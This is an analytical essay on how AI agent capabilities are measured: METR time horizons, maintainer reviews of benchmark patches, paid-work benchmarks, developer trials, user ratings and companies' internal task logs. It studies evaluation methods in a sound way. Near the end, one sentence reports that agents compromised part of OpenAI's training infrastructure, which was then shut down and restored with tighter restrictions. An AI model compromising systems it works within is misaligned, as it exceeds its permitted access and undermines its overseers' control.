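The argument fails if the errors grow or shrink with task length. Suppose a model's horizon appears to rise from 1 hour to 16 in 16 months, which is four doublings, or one every four months. If the short times are right but the 16-hour tasks really take 8, there were only three doublings, one every 5.3 months. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have assigned stronger people to harder tasks, though this can't be checked with the public data. The recorded times for those tasks would then be too short, and real progress would be faster than it appears. Kwa reports a related concern from his colleague Tom Cunningham that, because most long tasks have only estimated times, a consistent error in those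 estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

Even a well-measured past trend doesn't determine future growth. Jonas Moss, in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable growth curves to the version 1.1 data. The curves fitted almost equally well and were similar over the past, but their forecasts differed greatly. Kwa gives the example of a forecasting model in which changing only the assumption about how fast growth accelerates moves the predicted arrival of the first automated coder between 2028 and 2050.

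### Running out of long tasks

By early 2026, models were approaching the top of METR's task suite. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, recalls predicting in January that the longest time horizon, then about five hours, would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. A few weeks later, METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. Cotra did not take the 12 hours literally, because it had become hard to distinguish levels of ability. She reports that, of the suite's 19 software engineering tasks with estimated lengths above eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably.

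As a benchmark saturates, an agent's score stops rising, but its estimated horizon can become almost arbitrarily large. If the agent passed every run on every task, the best-fitting horizon would be infinite. If it failed only a few runs on long tasks, the estimate would depend on those failures.

METR's method for calculating intervals shows the problem. Suppose all of an agent's failures on long tasks come from two of the 80 task families. The method redraws 80 families at random, allowing repeats, and about 13% of the resulting samples include neither of those two. These samples contain no failures on long tasks, so they don't show where the agent's ability ends. The upper limit of a 95% interval depends on the top 2.5% of samples, so it would have almost no basis in the data.

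On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its graph, with a notice that "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." An estimate above 16 hours is evidence that the agent does well on most of the suite, but not that its horizon is 20 hours rather than 40.

One response is to use the 80% horizon, which was still only about an hour, within the range the suite covers well. But *My picture of the present in AI* warns that this measure increasingly depends on relatively niche tasks that are not central to automating software engineering or AI research. An agent that is excellent at ordinary programming could still have a short 80% horizon because it fails a few unusual one-hour tasks.

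Besides the cost, adding longer tasks makes it less clear what a time horizon means. Kwa notes that people usually do months-long projects with others, while METR's tasks are self-contained and involve no interaction with people. A three-year horizon could mean that an agent can work for three years with a manager's usual feedback, or with none. Evaluators would have to decide how much help the agent gets to define its horizon. Nguyen and Fithian add that the relation between human time and difficulty could bend again beyond 30 hours, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes.

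### Longer tasks and judgement

On 20 November 2026, METR published a major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that are estimated to take humans much longer than the earlier ones. It finds that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

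Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months for the original graph, but the figure depends on the period and the tasks. Using its first suite, METR estimated about seven months for 2019 to 2025. Using version 1.1, it estimated 4.3 months for models released since 2023 and 2.9 months for those released since 2024. Reports of a doubling time should therefore always state the period and the suite version. Testing whether progress accelerated would require comparing two periods using the same tasks.

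The longer tasks make it possible to measure stronger models, but they increase reliance on estimated times. If 80% of estimates are accurate to within a factor of four, as Barry found for the older suite, a task listed at 100 hours could plausibly take from 25 to 400 hours. Estimates for longer tasks could be less accurate, since fewer people have completed anything comparable.

METR also tested models on work that requires judgement, and they did less well at it than at coding. Newsroom America describes two of these tests. In one, models scored philosophical arguments and fell short of human performance. In the other, they designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

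A likely reason for the gap is how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. This works well in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer at once. It is harder to apply to decisions such as which research direction to pursue, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was good.

The same difference biases the time horizon itself. METR needs a clear pass or fail for every run to fit its curve, so most of its tasks have automatic graders. Kwa points out that developers can turn anything with an automatic grader into training material. Models are therefore likely to do best on the kind of task that is easiest to include in the suite, even if they have never seen the particular tasks.

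The judgement tests help to correct this bias, but their results are harder to interpret. Experts judge proposed evaluations by their own standards and may disagree about which ideas are promising. Mixing in proposals by people, and hiding who wrote each one, would provide a useful control. If the researchers also rejected most of the human proposals, the models' poor results would reflect a high standard more than a particular weakness of AI. Repeating the assessment with a second group of researchers would show how much the results depend on who is judging.

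## Checking agentic scores against real work

To gather predictive evidence about useful work, evaluators need an outside criterion, which is a measure of the work that doesn't depend on the benchmark's own grader. There are five main sources:

| Outside criterion | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expert review of outputs | Whether professionals would accept work that passed an automatic test | Experts disagree, and they usually judge a first attempt that the agent cannot revise |
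| Controlled trial with workers | Whether access to AI changes how fast or how well people work | It is slow and expensive, and it does not show what an agent can do alone |
| Users' ratings | Which of two agents people prefer for their own tasks | Few users leave ratings, and satisfied users may not have checked the work |
| Paid projects | Whether an agent's work would satisfy a paying client | They cover only work that fits in a written brief |
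| Logs of internal use | How often agents finish the tasks an organisation actually gives them | Users choose what to delegate, and somebody has to infer the outcome |

The right criterion for checking a score depends on the claim the score is meant to support. A company that wants to replace a contractor should look at results from paid projects, while one that wants to help its own staff work faster should look at trials.

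### Reviews by maintainers

SWE-bench Verified is well suited to expert review because its tasks come from real projects, whose maintainers can judge an agent's patch as they would any other contribution. METR recruited four such maintainers and published the results in March 2026. They reviewed 296 patches for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, covering three of its twelve repositories (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest). The patches came from five models, ranging from a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The benchmark's hidden tests had passed 265 of them. METR used the 31 that had failed to check whether good patches could fail the tests, which happened on only one of 27 tasks.

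The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. METR also gave them 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had already accepted. This time, the maintainers accepted only 68% of them.

METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. Suppose an agent passes the tests on 60% of tasks, and maintainers would accept its patches on 24%. The adjusted acceptance rate is 0.24/0.68, or 35%, so the gap between the pass rate and the acceptance rate is 25 percentage points instead of 36. On average, METR found a gap of 24 points with this adjustment and 35 without it. Even with the adjustment, maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

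The adjustment assumes that maintainers would also reject 32% of good patches by agents. That rate is uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. A 95% interval for the 68% acceptance rate runs from about 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted rate in the example between 30% and 44%. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. Maintainers may also accept some bad patches. If they accept one in ten of the bad patches that pass the tests, the adjusted rate falls from 35% to 31%.

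The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches. Some patches passed the tests without fixing the problem, which is a fault in the tests. Others broke code elsewhere in the project. The rest worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but its acceptance rate barely rose because most of the additional passing patches were badly written or ignored conventions. GPT-5 did considerably worse on code quality than the Claude models, a difference that test results alone would not have shown.

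Agents had only one attempt, whereas human contributors normally revise a patch after a maintainer comments on it. METR therefore does not conclude that the agents could not produce acceptable patches, and it expects that better instructions would solve many of the problems. However, the maintainers ignored the usual requirement to include tests with a patch, which favoured the agents. A fairer comparison would give agents one round of feedback and compare their revised patches with those of new human contributors.

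The 24-point gap describes agents from 2024 and 2025 and may be quite different for current ones. In METR's data, acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. The study therefore gives little indication of whether the gap has since widened or narrowed.

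### Code quality in current benchmarks

Newer benchmarks could include the qualities that maintainers care about, but most still rely on tests. *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (Berndt, Ralph and colleagues, 2026) examined nine coding benchmarks that developers used for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. One had too little documentation to analyse. Of the other eight, only two explicitly stated what ability they measure, and seven used the share of tasks passed as a main metric.

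Two benchmarks also score quality with rubrics. FrontierCode, whose tasks come from the maintainers of 36 projects, is meant to measure whether a maintainer would merge the code. Its rubric covers the quality of the agent's tests, whether the agent changed only what it needed to, and whether it followed the project's conventions. Code that fails any essential criterion scores zero. The SWE-Atlas rubrics cover maintainability and the completeness of answers. In both benchmarks, a language model makes some of these judgements, and Berndt and colleagues say that researchers still need to validate the model's judgements.

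A direct way to check the rubric would be to ask maintainers to review a sample of FrontierCode submissions. If the rubric predicted their decisions better than the tests did, that would be good evidence for using it. Otherwise, the rubric might only reward code that another model rates highly.

Partial credit also needs checking against what users need. In Vibe Code Bench, where agents build web applications, a workflow passes if at least 90% of its steps succeed. A ten-step shopping workflow would pass if every step except payment succeeded.

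Berndt and colleagues describe their study as preliminary. One author read the papers and inferred the ability a benchmark was meant to measure when its paper did not state it. The team also did not examine how each benchmark's designers had validated it, so the findings suggest possible problems but do not show that any of these benchmarks is invalid.

### Professional deliverables and paid projects

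Outside programming, two benchmarks compare agents' work with that of paid professionals. One is GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025. Professionals in 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a legal brief or a financial spreadsheet, and supplied a finished example of each. Other experts in the same occupation compare a model's version with the human one without knowing which is which. The score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties.

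The Remote Labor Index, released a month later by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed, including animations, architectural drawings and video games. Evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of comparisons on GDPval, while Manus, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects. Agents have improved greatly since then, so both figures are out of date, but the gap shows how much a claim about "real work" depends on which work the evaluators choose. The Remote Labor Index's freelance projects took people much longer on average than GDPval's tasks, and many required an agent to produce and inspect images, video or three-dimensional models.

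A win rate also doesn't measure how bad the losses are. Suppose half of an agent's reports are slightly better than a professional's and the other half are unusable. Its win rate is 50%, the same as that of an agent whose reports are always about as good as a professional's, but a client would have to replace half of the first agent's reports. Evaluators should therefore report the share of unusable work separately.

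Paid projects have prices, so an agent's score can be weighted by value. If an agent completes nine projects worth $100 each but fails one worth $2,000, it has completed 90% of the projects but only 31% of the work by value. The second figure is more relevant to a claim about how much paid work an agent could take over.

### Trials with developers

How often an agent finishes tasks alone doesn't determine how much time it saves people, since it may help with tasks it cannot finish and may waste their time when it fails. In a trial in early 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers work on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. The best models at the time could complete 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified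 tasks on their own, so a substantial benchmark score did not guarantee that experienced developers would save time.

That result is now out of date. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises a follow-up from February, which suggests that newer models speed developers up substantially. It also gives two reasons why the original design no longer measures this effect reliably.

One problem is selection. Some developers declined to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to help and did not want to work without it. Suppose AI saves 50% of the time on half of a developer's tasks and 10% on the rest, an average of 30%. If the developer keeps half of the first group out of the study, the average saving on the remaining tasks falls to about 23%. METR therefore believes that the true effect was probably larger than the effect measured in the raw data.

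The other problem is that developers now run several agents at once, which makes the time spent on each task misleading. Suppose a developer needs an hour per task without AI. With AI, three tasks run side by side and all finish after two hours. Each task appears to take twice as long, but the developer completes three tasks in the time two would have taken without AI. A trial could instead randomly assign whole weeks to be worked with or without AI, and measure how much work each developer completes. It would still be hard to recruit developers willing to spend weeks without AI, and to compare the value of what they produce.

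### Users' ratings

Ratings are easier to collect because people give them during their normal work. In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2026) studied over 36,000 sessions by 15,000 users of the coding agent OpenHands. They randomly assigned each new conversation one version of the agent. Each time the agent stopped, the user could rate it from one to five stars. Users rated only about 5% of interactions, which left 1,747 rated sessions.

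To make better use of the other sessions, the researchers trained a statistical model to predict ratings from 15 features, such as the tone of the user's messages and whether the agent pushed code to the project. They then estimated each version's average rating as

average real rating + λ × (average prediction for unrated sessions − average prediction for rated sessions)

where λ is a weight that depends on how well the predictions track real ratings. Suppose the real ratings average 4.1, and the model predicts an average of 4.0 for the rated sessions and 3.8 for the unrated ones. If λ is 0.5, the estimate is 4.1 − 0.1, or 4.0. The predictions were poor for individual sessions, with a correlation of only 0.29 with the real ratings, but the method still made the confidence intervals about 40% narrower.

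This method cannot fully correct for who chooses to leave a rating, because it assumes that rated and unrated sessions come from the same population. Chen and colleagues found that the two groups of sessions were similar on most features, but users who left ratings had sent noticeably more messages.

Users rated Claude Sonnet 4 about 6% higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They rated GPT-5 about 8% lower than Claude Sonnet 4, even though GPT-5 scored higher on six of the seven benchmarks in the study. Sessions with GPT-5 also had 32% fewer user messages and 16% fewer code pushes. Together with the lower ratings, these differences suggest that users gave up sooner, although fewer messages alone could mean that the agent needed less help.

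The researchers also matched each benchmark with users' tasks of the same kind, such as writing tests or fixing known bugs. For each model change, they checked whether ratings rose most on the kinds of task where benchmark scores rose most. They report a correlation of 0.66 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4, and −0.11 from Claude Sonnet 4 to GPT-5.

These correlations are much weaker evidence than the ratings, because each is based on only seven pairs of numbers. The paper gives the second correlation as −0.11 in the text and −0.18 in a table, but the seven pairs in that table give about +0.30. Leaving out one kind of task, repairing the automated checks that run on new code, changes it to −0.35. Even the 0.66 correlation has a 95% interval from roughly −0.2 to 0.9. The study therefore shows that a model with higher benchmark scores can get lower ratings, but it doesn't show that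 benchmark gains predicted satisfaction for one model change and not for the other.

User ratings measure the experience of using an agent, including its speed and how clearly it explains its work. They are a poor measure of time saved. In METR's trial, developers misjudged even whether AI had made them faster. Users may also miss faults that a maintainer would find. A study that collected user ratings and maintainers' reviews of the same patches would show how often the two differ.

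### Ranking agents by how well their results carry over

Collecting outside criteria takes time, so some researchers want leaderboards to include a test of whether rankings hold on new tasks. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) propose this in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, drawing on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark for agents that help maintain industrial equipment. In a competition with 149 teams, organisers compared rankings on a public leaderboard with those on hidden tasks. The rank correlation was 0.69 for planning, among the 20 teams they analysed, and −0.13 for execution, among 13 teams (95% interval about −0.64 to 0.45).

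The planning ranking partly carried over to the hidden tasks, although scores there were 11.3 points lower on average. The execution result is too imprecise to show that the public ranking was useless, since the true correlation could be moderately positive. Ties also make the planning ranking less informative, because the 20 teams had only eight different public scores.

Patel and colleagues suggest three tests of increasing difficulty:

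- Split the tasks at random and compare the rankings on the two parts.
- Rank agents on all but one kind of equipment, such as cooling machines and compressors, and see whether the ranking holds for the remaining kind, such as hydraulic pumps. Repeat this for each kind.
- Reword the tasks, rename the equipment, express dates differently or add irrelevant details, and see whether the ranking changes.

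They would then rank each agent by

*PV* = *αM* − *βS* − *γQ*

where *M* is its average score on the original tasks, *S* is the standard deviation of its rank across the three tests, and *Q* is the spread of its scores between tasks (the interquartile range). The weights *α*, *β* and *γ* are not yet fixed.

Suppose agent A averages 0.75 and ranks 1st, 6th and 8th in the three tests, while agent B averages 0.72 and ranks 3rd, 3rd and 4th. Their values of *S* are 2.9 and 0.5. With *α* = 1, *β* = 0.02 and *γ* = 0, A scores 0.69 and B scores 0.71, so B moves ahead because its ranks vary less.

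However, the formula penalises changes in rank without penalising poor ranks. An agent that averages 0.70 and comes 10th in all three tests has an *S* of zero, so it keeps its score of 0.70 and finishes ahead of A, even though A did better in every test. A simpler method would rank agents by their average results on the new tasks and report the variation alongside the average. Predictive validity is also a property of a benchmark's scores across many agents, so it makes more sense to publish one correlation for the benchmark than to build it into each agent's score.

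The paper is a proposal without new experiments, but it states what would count against it. For example, its concern would be largely moot if rankings correlated at 0.85 or higher in at least two of the three tests. Even then, the tests would show only that results carry over to other tasks of the same general type. If the same designers wrote the hidden tasks and used the same grader, agents could rank similarly on both sets and still produce work an engineer would reject.

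### Logs from inside AI companies

AI companies can also draw evidence from the thousands of real tasks their own researchers give to agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes an analysis in which an AI classifier estimates how long each task would take a person and judges whether the agent succeeded. The analysis leaves out tasks with uncertain outcomes, so the true success rate could be higher or lower than the reported one, as with benchmark attempts lost to server faults. Success rates had generally risen since January, but over half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

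The November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) used an updated method and counted only successes without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these results:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied greatly with the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, it was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes the other 75% of these coding tasks as failures, but agents may have completed some of them after a researcher stepped in. An agent that needs one correction during a four-hour task can still save a lot of time. In answer to a hypothetical survey question, the median OpenAI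 researcher was willing to give up 30% of the team's computing power to keep the agents. This suggests that researchers find them valuable, though it is also a self-report.

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise since March can't be attributed to better agents alone. For example, the overall success rate of an agent that completes 70% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones would rise from 23% to 46% if the share of easy tasks rose from 22% to 60%. But the September report found that researchers were delegating more complex work over time. If that is right, the agents improved by more than the table shows.

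### Do internal data contradict time horizons?

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used these data to argue that popular forecasts greatly exaggerate what agents can do. Naam, a futurist and novelist, had earlier written a sceptical essay about AI systems improving themselves. He compares extrapolated time horizons with those he derives from the companies' internal results for the same models. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as the one based on OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one based on Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon.

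He also compares the companies' results with an extrapolated horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September. This is 133 times his estimate for OpenAI and 177 times his estimate for Google, which implies internal 80% horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

A rough calculation from OpenAI's two October figures gives a similar result. If typical task lengths in the two bands are the geometric midpoints, 2.8 and 5.7 hours, success falls from 46% to 35% as tasks become about twice as long. Fitting METR's curve to these figures gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The 80% figure is very sensitive to small errors because it lies far below both bands. It would be 34 minutes if the success rates were 48% and 33%, and under 4 minutes if they were 44% and 37%. Data on shorter tasks would make the estimate more reliable.

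Naam's main point is plausible, and several of the studies above support it. Researchers' requests are often vaguer than benchmark tasks and depend more on knowledge of the company. Naam acknowledges that METR is working on this problem. But the size of his ratios depends on several assumptions. He responds to three objections in an addendum.

One objection is that the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) may not be the best basis for the comparison. The horizons were extrapolated to newer models from the past relation between ECI scores and time horizons, rather than measured by METR. METR's own 80% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was only about 70 minutes. Small errors in the index can also change the extrapolated horizon a lot. If the horizon doubled with every five points, a ten-point error would change it by a factor of four. The internal data may therefore conflict more with the extrapolation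 than with METR's measurements.

Another objection is that real work can include impossible tasks. METR tries to remove tasks that nobody could complete as written, but a researcher may ask an agent to make an idea work that turns out to be wrong, or to use data it has no permission to read. If 30% of the tasks in each of OpenAI's two bands were impossible, success on the rest would be 66% and 50%, and the same calculation would give an 80% horizon of about 77 minutes instead of 16. The gap would shrink from 33-fold to about sevenfold.

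METR and OpenAI may also measure human time differently. METR's task lengths are based on how long newcomers to a project take. If OpenAI's estimates are closer to the time its own researchers would need, OpenAI would count the same task as shorter. If a newcomer needs three times as long, the sevenfold gap would shrink further, to little more than twofold. These numbers are only illustrative, but a large ratio could come mostly from differences in the tasks and in how people estimate their length.

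The remaining objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam uses little Anthropic data because, he argues, the company has not published records of similar quality. He criticises it for making METR redact the strongest evidence from a November study of its research. According to Newsroom America, that study suggested AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic.

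Grendel1209 (2026) argues in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI's data should reduce confidence in that finding. OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, so a similar speed-up should be visible at OpenAI unless the companies use AI very differently. OpenAI researchers' use of agents had risen about tenfold since July and they were changing far more code, but the number of experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off.

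That is some evidence against a large acceleration, but experiments also require computing power. OpenAI shut down part of its training infrastructure on 20 July after agents had compromised it, then restored it with tighter restrictions. A flat number of experiments could mean that agents were not much help, or that researchers had more ideas than they had computing power to test. Better-chosen experiments could also speed up progress even if their number stayed the same.

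A company could resolve much of this dispute by rerunning a fixed sample of its researchers' past requests. It would restore each request's original files and tools, have both the March and October agents attempt every task, and ask researchers to judge the results without knowing which agent produced them. This would separate improvement in the agents from changes in what people delegate. If the company also timed newcomers on some of the tasks and had experts identify the impossible ones, the results would be on a scale comparable with METR's.
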